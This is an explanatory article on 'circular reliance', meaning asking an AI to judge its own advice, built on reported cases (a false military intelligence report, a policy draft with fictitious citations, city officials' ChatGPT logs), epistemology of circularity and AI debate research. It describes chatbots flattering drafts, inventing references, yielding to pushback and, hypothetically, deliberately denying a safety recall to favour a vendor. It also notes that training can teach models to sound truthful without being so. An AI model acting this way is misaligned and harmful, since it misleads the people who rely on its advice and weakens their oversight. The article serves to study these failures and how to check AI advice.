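# Circular reliance: asking an AI how to evaluate its own advice

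## What circular reliance is and where it has happened

Circular reliance is the use of an AI's answers to decide whether or how to rely on that AI's advice. It occurs when a person gets a recommendation from a chatbot and then asks the same chatbot whether the recommendation is sound, how to test it, or how to put it into practice. The person asks because the AI might be wrong, but if it is, the follow-up answers may be wrong too, possibly in the same way, so agreement between the answers doesn't show that they are accurate. Philosophers call the general pattern epistemic circularity, which means supporting a source's reliability with beliefs that come from that source.

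The adviser is the AI whose recommendation is under consideration. An independent check is a test that does not depend on the adviser being reliable and does not share its likely errors. For example, you could check a bathroom scale with a bag of flour of known weight.

### Three questions to the same adviser

Suppose a hospital's purchasing manager is choosing between two infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The manager asks a chatbot which one to buy, and it recommends the cheaper one.

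If the manager asks the chatbot whether its advice is sound and it says yes, the answer is a self-endorsement, meaning an adviser's own statement that its advice is sound or has passed a test the adviser proposed. The answer gives the manager no new data from the pumps, and if the chatbot misread a specification the first time, it may well misread it again.

Asking how to test the advice is usually more productive. If the chatbot proposes running both pumps for a day and measuring how much fluid each one delivers, the hospital's technicians can do that with a measuring cylinder, and the reading won't depend on the chatbot. The choice of test is still circular, though. The chatbot chose to measure flow, which wouldn't reveal a faulty alarm, and it also chose how long to run the test and how large an error would count as a failure.

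The manager can also ask how to carry out the advice, and the chatbot will write the purchase order, the training notes for the nurses and the settings to enter. By then the manager has already decided to rely on the chatbot, and the reliance is circular because the chatbot also determines how its advice is carried out. It can make new mistakes in these documents after any check the manager made of the recommendation, and the documents go to people who never saw the conversation.

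Someone who takes an AI's advice and asks nothing further is relying on the AI, but not circularly. Much of that behaviour falls under automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Public cases tend to mix circular and non-circular reliance, and outsiders often cannot tell what a user asked after the first answer.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with the finding that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Everything publicly known about it comes from their four unnamed sources, who were familiar with the episode.

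By that account, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (such as intercepted communications) from government databases, and it misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which retells CNN's story at length, military decision-makers are used to treating that format as reliable.

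The military began planning to intercept the ship. Two of the sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of them and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials didn't look at the intelligence behind the report until just before the operation. They found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had got the material wrong, and the operation stopped.

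This account has large gaps. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so the judgement that the report was "entirely false" depends on one source's word. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the regional command where the intelligence originated, gave CNN a comment. Many outlets ran the story within a day, but they were all repeating CNN. Counting them as separate confirmations would be what intelligence analysts call circular reporting.

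The case is mainly evidence of circular reliance in carrying out AI advice. The published accounts don't describe the analyst asking the chatbot whether its identification was right or how to test it, and it is unclear from them whether the same AI did both jobs. But the second use of AI made the first harder to question. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A reader further up the chain saw what looked like an analyst's own assessment of the sources, apparently with no sign that a chatbot had made it.

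Officials caught the error by going back to material that existed before the chatbot processed it, so their check was independent in the sense given above. The analyst had access to the same material at the start. The published accounts do not explain what prompted officials to look, so it is hard to say whether a safeguard or somebody's hunch led them to the error. Schuler also relays CNN's finding that US military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

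### South Africa's draft AI policy

The South African case involved a much easier check. The cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment in March 2026, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news service. TheText appeared in the Government Gazette on 10 April and proposed a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an AI Regulatory Authority. About two weeks later, the news outlet News24 discovered that several of the academic journals in the draft's reference list were "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, puts the share of fictitious academic references at 10% or more.

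The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the withdrawal on 26 April. *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (Reuters, 2026) quotes him as saying "the most plausible explanation" was that the draft included AI-generated citations which nobody had properly verified. This is an inference, but a good one, because chatbots are well known for inventing plausible references. The title of *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) comes from the minister's own later account. The replacement has been slow. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that, as of late October, the redraft was due before cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in November the officials redrafting the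 policy told a parliamentary committee they had no mandate to brief it.

In its commentary, DLA Piper goes further than the minister did and takes the false references as a sign that AI tools generated the policy that was supposed to govern them. That may be so, but the false references don't show how much of the rest of the text came from a chatbot, or whether any of the proposed institutions did.

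No one has published a record of the drafters asking an AI whether the references were real, so as far as is known, this is unverified reliance rather than circular reliance. It is still relevant because references let a reader check a claim against something other than its author. When one system supplies both the claim and the reference, an independent check seems to be available, and a reader who sees a long list of journals may assume the checking has been done. Looking up the journals would have quickly revealed the problem in this case, but the draft went through a department and a cabinet before a newsroom looked them up.

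### Bellingham's policy on chatbots, written with a chatbot

The clearest documented case of someone asking an AI how people should rely on AI comes from the city government of Bellingham, Washington. The broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS used public records requests to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from officials in the state, including a staffer in Bellingham's IT department. *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (Sanford, 2025) reports that over more than a year the staffer asked ChatGPT many questions about AI policy, and asked it to "create an example ai policy for a city government".

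Seven of the ten guiding principles in the city's draft AI policy, which officials sent to union leaders in the spring of 2025, appear to be partly copied from ChatGPT's output. The main change was replacing "AI system" with "solution". A line encouraging the use of AI to improve public services was almost identical to ChatGPT's.

Don Burdick, the city's IT director, told Sanford that staff had vetted the output and that there was "a lot of back-and-forth". He also said there is nothing wrong with asking an AI to build a process and talk a person through it. He has a point, since such principles are fairly generic. Sanford notes that the policies of Spokane and Seattle share similar core ideas, so ChatGPT's list may be close to what a committee would have written. Sanford reports no principle that is wrong or that favours ChatGPT's maker.

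The logs do show where the starting list came from. A reviewer can fairly easily strike a bad principle from a list of ten. Noticing that a principle is missing is harder, especially when the reviewer is discussing the list with the system that left it out. Everett, a city in the same state, instead modelled its AI policy on a template from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US cities that collaborate on AI in government. That template may have gaps too, but unless the coalition's members also asked ChatGPT, those gaps don't come from the product the policy is meant to regulate.

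### Officials asking chatbots for policy advice

The same logs contain many more ordinary requests for advice. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes staff asking about increasing housing supply, gunshot detection tools, and which policy questions Everett should consider in a draft ordinance on tenant protections. When staff asked for feedback on reports and policies, the chatbot tended to praise them, using words like "excellent" and "well-crafted". It called one proposed zoning policy for a low-income neighbourhood "thoughtfully designed". Sanford quotes examples without counting them, so we don't know how common such praise was. Still, if an adviser calls nearly every draft excellent, the word does not help anyone tell a good draft from a bad one.

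An Everett staffer had ChatGPT identify the main themes in public comments on the city's comprehensive plan, which guides its future development, and then asked it about the accuracy of its own work. ChatGPT had put 29 comments in a "high growth" category and reported significant concern about the pace of development. "Are you sure this analysis is correct?" the staffer wrote, adding that the 29 comments seemed to support more housing and higher density. ChatGPT thanked the staffer and offered a revised analysis.

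Asking the AI to check itself helped here only because the staffer read the 29 comments. Otherwise, the chatbot would have offered either a reassurance or an apology, and the staffer could not have told which was warranted. A chatbot that gives way to a correct objection might also give way to a mistaken one.

Staff also tried to get accurate answers by asking for them. One told ChatGPT that factual accuracy was paramount, then wrote "Do not hallucinate" after catching mistakes about the share of residents in each racial group who were burdened by housing costs. That instruction could only work if the system could already distinguish its true statements from its false ones, and again it was a person who found the errors. The city council later approved updates that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's output, and the published documents do not appear to contain factual inaccuracies. The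 Everett logs therefore also support human review, at least where staff know the subject and have the source material to hand.

There are also reports of the same habit at a much higher level, but the evidence is much thinner. In October 2026 two Democratic members of Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump about press reports of a meeting with Elon Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the letter, which cites reports that Trump spent hours talking to Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. Trump reportedly asked it, among other things, how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. The letter repeats what others reported and does not establish what Grok answered, whether the answer influenced anyone, or whether Trump questioned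 it.

Raskin and Garcia asked for a briefing on, among other things, how the White House retains its AI inputs and outputs. Retention matters because circular reliance leaves traces in the chat log but hardly any in the final document. The Washington State cases are known in detail because reporters obtained the logs, but even those logs are incomplete. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford that her chats were missing because she had not been logged in. The few documented cases are therefore a poor guide to how common the practice is.

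### How it goes wrong

The cases above went wrong, or might have, in different ways. The hospital manager and the infusion pumps can illustrate the full range.

- *Self-endorsement taken as evidence.* The manager asks the chatbot whether its recommendation is sound, gets a yes, and writes "reviewed" in the purchase file.
- *Tests chosen to suit the advice.* The chatbot proposes a trial of battery life and ease of cleaning, where the recommended pump does well, and leaves out the alarm, where it does badly.
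- *Evidence selected by the adviser.* The manager asks for the research behind the recommendation and receives four favourable studies but no mention of a safety recall.
- *The adviser's framing inherited by the reviewer.* A colleague who reviews the advice compares the two pumps with great care and never asks whether repairing the old ones would be cheaper.
- *Errors shared by adviser and checker.* The manager puts the question to a second chatbot, which learned from much of the same text and repeats the same outdated safety limit.
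- *Changes slipped in during implementation.* The chatbot drafts the contract, and the draft contains a five-year maintenance agreement that nobody had discussed.
- *Deliberate deception.* A chatbot whose developer built it to promote one manufacturer has the recall notice in its files and denies, when the manager asks, that any recall exists.

Only deliberate deception requires bad intent. The other six can happen when the adviser is doing its best and the user is acting in good faith. An AI that misunderstands what matters in a pump will propose tests based on that misunderstanding, and its recommendation will pass them. A maintenance agreement can end up in a contract because most contracts of that type have one. The ship, South African and Everett cases can be explained without bad intent, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the AI was deceiving anyone.

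Some of the six can also be deliberate, whether the intent is the machine's or a person's. NWPB's *Bellingham employee used AI in awarding city contract* (2026) describes records in which a Bellingham employee asks ChatGPT for help steering a city contract to a preferred vendor. According to the radio station KAFE, the employee used the chatbot to draft requirements that would "favor" VertexOne over a competitor, Origin SmartCity, although VertexOne's bid was $1 million higher. The city opened an investigation. Lund called the allegations serious and said there seemed to be more context than the public records contained. If the records mean what they appear to mean, the employee chose the vendor first and then had the chatbot write requirements to fit. Someone who saw only the finished requirements would have had trouble telling them from honest ones, or from ones that an AI had skewed by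 mistake.

People hold four main views on when circular reliance matters and how to fix it. The strictest is that an AI's endorsement of its own advice is not evidence for that advice, and that only an independent check is enough. Some AI researchers would instead have AIs argue against each other, so that a person who could not have checked the advice alone can judge between them. Others would test an AI on questions whose answers people can verify and, if it does well enough, act on its judgement on questions whose answers they cannot verify. The fourth view, which draws on military and intelligence practice, is that the challenge must come from a separate team of people whose job is to attack the plan.

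## The view that an AI's endorsement of its own advice is not evidence

On the strictest of the four views, a person who asks an AI whether its advice is sound learns almost nothing if it says yes. Philosophers made the same argument about eyesight, memory and car fuel gauges before chatbots existed. They still disagree about what exactly is wrong with using a source to confirm its own reliability, but they disagree much less when the source is already in doubt, as it usually is when someone asks a chatbot about its own advice.

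### Checking eyesight by looking

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs in the situations people normally meet. The simplest way is to compile a track record. One person believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, someone else goes to look, and the belief counts as a success if the bird is there. But even if 97% of a large sample of such beliefs passed, the people checking them would also have relied on eyesight. Using a camera wouldn't avoid this problem, because somebody would have to look at the photograph.

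The premises of this argument are about goldfinches and trees, not the reliability of perception, but anyone who had to defend them would end up appealing to the reliability of perception. Alston called this epistemic circularity, to distinguish it from logical circularity, where the conclusion is one of the premises. He called a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to draw on that source, and he thought perception, memory, introspection and reasoning were plausible examples.

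An AI adviser is not basic in this sense. Hospitals could test infusion pumps before chatbots existed, and they can still do so without one. Alston asked what circular arguments are worth when no other kind is available, so even where he defends them, he gives a chatbot user no reason to rely on one.

### The fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published an example in which a better check is available and nobody uses it. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets it out step by step. A driver called Roxanne reads her car's fuel gauge every day. The gauge happens to be accurate, but she has never looked into whether it is. She reasons as follows:

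1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right this time.
4. (After many days and many different readings) The gauge has been right every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

She gets the first line by looking at the dashboard and the second by trusting the gauge, as any driver would. The third follows logically from the first two. The fourth adds up the daily results, and the fifth is an ordinary induction from a long record without failures. Each step looks harmless, yet Roxanne has concluded that her gauge is reliable without ever checking the fuel level any other way, and her record would have been just as perfect if the gauge had been wrong every day.

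Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Titelbaum changes the example to show that the problem isn't the step from many days to a general rule. Suppose Roxanne knows from the start that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. By the same reasoning, she can now conclude from a single reading that it is always right, which is even harder to believe.

People can easily keep such a record for a chatbot without noticing, though few would write it out. Someone who has taken a chatbot's advice for months and "never had a problem with it" may have checked some of the answers or seen how they turned out. If not, their spotless record comes only from comparing the chatbot's answers with those same answers.

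Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond gauges, and he called it the problem of easy knowledge. Stuchlik, in *Epistemological disjunctivism and easy knowledge*, distinguishes two versions of it. One is track-record reasoning like Roxanne's, and the other needs only a deduction. For example, a person sees a table that looks red and concludes that it is red. If it is red, it is not a white table under a red lamp. The person seems to have ruled out trick lighting just by looking, although a white table under a red lamp would have looked the same. A chatbot user can similarly conclude that a contract is safe because the chatbot found it safe, and then deduce that the chatbot did not miss a dangerous clause.

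Titelbaum reports Cohen's diagnosis that the problem arises for any theory on which a source can give people good grounds for a belief before they have grounds for thinking the source reliable. What people gain in this way is usually called basic knowledge, a term Kallestrup also uses in *Bootstrap and rollback*. Without basic knowledge, people would have to establish the reliability of every source before using it, so they would have nothing to start from. Titelbaum also cites James Van Cleve's argument that any theory which blocks bootstrapping is open to scepticism. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) raises a simple point in favour of self-certification: if a method is legitimate, why shouldn't people use it to certify itself?

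### What the defenders of circular arguments accept

The gauge example was aimed at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification. Since Roxanne's gauge is accurate, a reliabilist must grant that she is justified in believing the tank is full, and the rest of her reasoning seems to follow. Reliabilists can accept this result and argue that such reasoning is less bad than it looks, or they can deny that their theory permits it.

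Alston had already argued for tolerating this kind of circularity. In his view, someone who sees a tree is justified in believing it is there as long as the belief comes from experience in the normal way and no stronger reason counts against it. The person can rely on eyesight without first having grounds for thinking it reliable. If people did need such grounds, Alston argues, they would need further grounds for relying on those, and so on without end. So the premises of a track-record argument can be justified before its conclusion is, and can then support that conclusion.

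This leaves circular arguments with a modest use. Someone who has always trusted their eyes without thinking about it can use the track record to turn that habit into a considered belief. But Alston concedes that the argument cannot rationally persuade someone who completely doubts the source, because that person has no reason to accept the premises. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure*, rejects even this use. He argues that people's justification for the premises of a circular argument does not transfer to the conclusion, and that the reliabilist defences fail.

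In 2010, Jonathan Weisberg proposed a more exact account of where bootstrapping goes wrong. Roxanne's evidence is a list of readings (full, a quarter, a half). The list alone doesn't make it any likelier that the gauge is accurate, since a faulty gauge could have produced it too. She gets further only by inferring the fuel levels from the readings and then treating those levels as fresh data. Weisberg's rule is roughly that conclusions drawn from some evidence cannot help to support a further conclusion that the evidence would not support without them. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) objects that a blanket ban on this type of reasoning is unwarranted, and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to stop the gauge argument. Both sides reject Roxanne's reasoning but disagree about how much other reasoning must be rejected with it.

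Titelbaum looks instead at what Roxanne could have found out. He starts from an old idea that an investigation can support a claim only if it could also have counted against it. In what he calls a "no-lose investigation", the person does not yet have justification for the claim, knows that the investigation will not justify its opposite, and knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify it. He argues that no correct theory should allow such investigations, except in a few odd cases, such as those involving memory loss.

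He illustrates this with a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to spend the evening describing his conquests, truthfully if the rumour is right and with convincing inventions if it is wrong. The rumour is right, and every story the jester tells is true. The king still learns nothing about whether the rumour is right, because he would have heard equally convincing stories in either case.

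A chatbot told to explain why its recommendation is correct will give an explanation whether or not the recommendation is any good. Asking "is this correct?" is somewhat better, since the chatbot can answer no.

### When the source is already in doubt

In 2004, Michael Bergmann built on Alston's concession about doubters to distinguish malignant from benign circularity. Roughly, the circle is malignant when a person seriously doubts a source, is unsure enough to want outside confirmation of it, or ought to be in either position. It can be benign when no such doubt has come up and none should have. For example, a driver with no reason to doubt the fuel gauge can keep relying on it, but after running out of fuel with the gauge at half, the driver cannot find out whether it works by reading it again.

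By that standard, most people who ask a chatbot whether its advice is sound are in the malignant case, because asking is a way of expressing doubt. A purchasing manager who had no doubts about the recommended pump would have ordered it without asking. Bergmann's "ought to" also covers a user who has no real doubt and asks as a formality, if the system is known to make mistakes on that kind of question.

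*What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) distinguishes bootstrapping from self-verification and argues, with qualifications, that asking a doubtful source about its own reliability is no worse than asking it about anything else. A suspect witness's claim to be honest is weak evidence, and so is his account of where he was on Tuesday. On this view, the manager's mistake is to trust the chatbot's second answer more than the first.

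Some ways of questioning an AI about its own advice can also help. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* treats it as foolish to confirm a crystal ball by consulting the crystal ball, and as dogmatic to believe a witness reliable solely because he says so. But it finds nothing vicious in critically using a rich body of a witness's testimony to judge how reliable he is. The details of long testimony may conflict with each other or with things the listener knows. A manager who asks twenty specific questions about a pump might catch the chatbot in a contradiction. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence of reliability than a contradiction is of error, because a chatbot that misread the specification at the start may repeat the misreading in every answer.

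### What a yes is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to measure this. The figures that follow are fictitious. Suppose that, once the adviser has made its recommendation, there is a 70% chance that the advice is good. Asked whether the advice is sound, the adviser endorses good advice 95% of the time and bad advice 90% of the time. An outside test, such as a trial by the hospital's own technicians, passes good advice 90% of the time and bad advice 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 700 are good and 300 are bad, and the results look like this:

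| Result | Good advice | Bad advice | Chance that the advice is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser endorses it | 665 | 270 | 71% |
| Adviser declines to endorse it | 35 | 30 | 54% |
| Outside test: pass | 630 | 60 | 91% |
| Outside test: fail | 70 | 240 | 23% |

The endorsement raises the manager's confidence that the advice is good from 70% to about 71%. A refusal to endorse lowers it to about 54%, so a refusal deserves attention. But the adviser refuses in only 65 cases out of 1,000, and in more than half of those the advice was good. It also endorses 270 of the 300 bad recommendations, while the outside test passes 60.

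What matters is the ratio between the two endorsement rates. In terms of odds, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a yes if the advice is good ÷ chance of a yes if it is bad)

That ratio is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, for the endorsement and 90 ÷ 20, or 4.5, for a pass on the outside test. If the two rates were equal, the ratio would be 1 and an endorsement would not be evidence, however often good advice received one. A self-endorsement with these rates is therefore still evidence, but so weak that a manager could ignore it without losing much.

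The manager can't make up for this by asking again if every yes comes from the same misreading, because the answers are then not independent. If each new yes were independent of the earlier ones, ten of them would bring the probability to about 80%, and it would take 28 to match a single pass on the outside test. Ludwig Wittgenstein made fun of this kind of confirmation by describing a man who buys more copies of the morning paper to make sure that a report in it is true.

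Goldman (2001) proves a general version of this point in *Experts*. Suppose one person, X, believes a claim and a second person, Y, agrees. Once X's belief is counted, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the ratio of the chance that Y would agree with X if the claim were true to the chance that Y would agree if it were false. For a guru's blind follower, both chances are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds for someone who follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, if the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

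That last case is relevant to chatbots, which often word their answers differently each time and sometimes reverse them. A user may take an occasional reversal as a sign that the chatbot is reconsidering. On Goldman's analysis, a chatbot's agreement with its earlier advice is evidence only if it reverses itself more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can meet this standard. Y may reach the belief by a separate route, like a second eyewitness. Or Y may listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. An AI reviewing its own advice cannot do the first, but the philosophical arguments do not rule out the second. Whether models do it depends on how strongly they favour their own output and how often they repeat their own errors, both of which researchers can measure.

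### Verdicts and checkable reasons

Goldman mainly asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to use, and cannot become an expert before deciding. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence the novice might have: the two experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, signs of bias, and their past records. He thinks past records may be the best of these, since a novice can often see afterwards whether a prediction came true or a repair worked.

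Someone relying on a single chatbot is worse off than Goldman's novice, because no rival expert points out the chatbot's mistakes. The chatbot's endorsement of its own advice would fit Goldman's list of evidence only as agreement from another expert, but it comes from the same expert. The user can still examine the chatbot's arguments, which are more useful than a verdict.

In Goldman's terms, an argument gives a listener *direct* justification when the listener can see that its premises are true and support the conclusion. It gives *indirect* justification when the listener cannot see all of this but infers from how well the speaker argues that the speaker knows the subject. An expert who answers every objection, while the opponent leaves several unanswered, probably knows more. Goldman warns that quickness and smoothness are poor signs of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached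 witnesses have them too. They are even weaker signs in a chatbot, which can be equally fluent whether its answer is right or wrong.

Direct justification doesn't depend on who offers the argument. If the chatbot points to a page of the pump's manual that gives the alarm limits, and the manager finds them there, the manager now has the manual as evidence. The same goes for a calculation that the manager can redo. This would hold even if the chatbot's reliability were in doubt or it were trying to mislead. When an Everett staffer challenged ChatGPT's summary of public comments, the evidence was in the 29 comments, which the staffer had read.

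Until somebody looks it up, a citation is only another claim by the adviser. The references in South Africa's draft AI policy looked like reasons a reader could check, but some of the journals they cited did not exist.

A novice also cannot evaluate many of the reasons behind expert advice. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when the listener cannot judge whether it is true, and he expects such statements to make up a large part of any expert's argument. Even a listener who understands the premises may be unable to tell how strongly they support the conclusion. A manager can confirm that a study exists and reports a 2% error rate without knowing whether 2% is dangerous for the drugs the hospital uses.

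An adviser's reasons can also all be true and still mislead if the adviser leaves out others. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who saw only the company-sponsored reports could confirm that each one existed and quoted its figures correctly, and still get far too rosy a picture. A verified reason is evidence for what it supports, but there may still be stronger reasons on the other side. The user can ask the chatbot for those and check them in the same way, but will need another source for any reasons it still omits.

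Under the strict view, a user can still ask an AI for sources, calculations, objections, and observations that would show its advice to be wrong, and then check them, but cannot count the AI's endorsement of its own advice as one of those checks.

### How often advisers endorse bad advice

The philosophical arguments give reasons why a yes might be worthless, but they can't establish how much a particular AI's yes is worth. That depends on how often the AI endorses its good advice and how often it endorses its bad advice. Suppose the fictitious adviser still endorses 95% of its good advice, but only half of its bad advice. A yes then raises the manager's confidence in the advice from 70% to about 82%. If the adviser endorsed only 20% of its bad advice, a yes would raise that confidence to about 92%, slightly higher than a pass on the outside test would.

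There is reason to expect the two rates to be close, since whatever misreading or bias produced the bad advice will probably shape the endorsement too. But finding a mistake in a finished answer can be easier than avoiding it, as when people proofread their own writing, so an AI might catch on a second pass what it missed on the first.

The strict view rests on the factual claim that AI advisers endorse their bad advice nearly as often as their good advice. This may be true for some models and some kinds of question and false for others. To test it, someone has to compare a chatbot's endorsements with answers established by other means. A user cannot test it by asking the chatbot how often it endorses bad advice, since the reply would come from the same source whose reliability is in doubt.

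## The view that opposing AIs can make advice checkable

Unlike Goldman's novice, someone who consults a single chatbot hears no rival expert. Some AI researchers would add a second AI that succeeds only if it shows that the first is wrong. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as a scheme for "safely receiving advice from highly capable AI systems".

The judge is the person, or sometimes the weaker AI model, that decides which answer is right. Researchers mostly study debate as a way to train AI, with the judge's verdicts as the reward, but a manager deciding whether to approve a purchase could use the same procedures to check a single recommendation.

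### Consultancy, open consultancy and debate

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline to compare with debate. A judge who has not read a short story sees a question about it and two possible answers. The experimenters randomly assign one of the answers to a consultant who has read the story, so the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The judge can question the consultant, who can reveal short passages that the software marks as genuine quotations. The judge decides when to stop and gives a probability for each answer.

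In debate, the experimenters assign opposing answers to two experts who have read the story. Each expert writes an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then the judge and the two experts take turns.

The scoring rewards judges for accuracy and debaters for persuasion. A judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that penalty, a judge who ends with 80% on the right answer scores −0.32, and one who ends with 20% on it scores −2.32. Under this rule, judges do best on average by stating what they believe. A debater's score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to that debater's answer, whether or not it is right.

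Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the AI choose which answer to argue for. During training, a non-expert considers the AI's argument and estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and that estimate is the AI's reward. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added a debate version, in which one AI chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it.

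| Procedure | Who chooses the answers | What the judge sees | What the AI gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | The experimenters, at random | One AI's case and its replies to questions | The judge's confidence in the assigned answer |
| Open consultancy | The AI | One AI's case and its replies to questions | The judge's confidence in the chosen answer |
| Debate | The experimenters, who give the two AIs opposing answers | Both cases and each side's attacks on the other | Winning the judge over from the opponent |
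| Open debate | One AI, with the opposite answer going to the other | Both cases and each side's attacks on the other | Winning the judge over from the opponent |

Ordinary use of a chatbot is closest to open consultancy. The chatbot itself chooses which infusion pump to recommend, argues for it and answers the manager's questions, and no other AI argues for the rejected pump. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) also compares everyday review of a model's answer to consultancy.

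Roger argues that the resemblance extends to how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers, and a reward model trained to predict their ratings scores new ones. When a question calls for a justification, a high-scoring answer is more or less a convincing one. The two differences Roger notes are that the reward model usually takes account of more than how convincing an answer is, and that it may already have the right answers to many training questions. Michael and colleagues warn that when raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound truthful, which may not be the same as being truthful.

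Roger still thinks open consultancy can work. Suppose the AI's best case for the right answer would leave the judge 70% convinced, and its best case for the wrong one 60%. An AI that chooses whichever answer it can argue more convincingly will then always choose the right one, though it would always choose the wrong one if the figures were reversed. A researcher who replied beneath the post doubts that the truth has this advantage when the judge hears only one side. An AI could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who saw only one of them might accept it, but a judge who saw both would know that one was wrong.

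### The case for an opponent

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original game. Two AIs see a question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one AI gains the other loses.

The argument for expecting honesty is that a false claim has a flaw somewhere. If a plan won't save money, at least one of the figures or steps behind the promised saving must be wrong or missing. The opponent wins by pointing to the flaw, and can also attack any false statement the defender uses to cover it. A defender who expects this does better to tell the truth from the start. This argument depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute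 a lie". They say only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, arguing before a human judge about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who decided after Bob's first statement, or after Alice's reply, would have missed a relevant fact. The debate therefore continues until one AI has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure much earlier. The AIs follow one line of argument rather than listing every advantage of both places, and an AI that abandons its line, for example by switching to Hawaii, loses.

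An opponent's failure to find a flaw is evidence for the advice, and the ratio used earlier for self-endorsements also measures how strong that evidence is. Suppose an opponent fails to find a convincing flaw in 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. The ratio is 4.5, so surviving the debate is as strong a sign of a good plan as a pass from the hospital's technicians. If the opponent also fails to find one in 85% of bad plans, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and surviving the debate is no better evidence than the fictitious adviser's self-endorsement. The reward gives the opponent a reason to look for flaws, but doesn't guarantee that it can find them.

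### From a five-year plan to a single price

Suppose the adviser says that choosing the cheaper pump will save the hospital $120,000 over five years. The manager can't audit five years of costs but can look up a price. With fictitious figures, a debate might go like this:

1. The adviser splits its claim into three parts. Buying 200 of the cheaper pumps saves $100,000, servicing them saves $20,000, and the disposable tubing costs the same for either pump.
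2. The manager confirms that the parts, if true, add up to $120,000.
3. The opponent accepts the purchase and servicing figures but contests the tubing.
4. The adviser splits the tubing claim in two. The hospital uses 50,000 sets a year, and a set costs $4.00 for either pump.
5. The opponent accepts the number of sets but says that a set for the cheaper pump costs $4.60.
6. The manager opens the supplier's current quotation and finds $4.60.

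An extra 60 cents on 250,000 sets comes to $150,000, so the plan would lose $30,000.

The final step meets the strict view's standard for an independent check because the supplier's quotation doesn't depend on either AI. The debate helped by identifying a figure that decided the question and that the manager could check.

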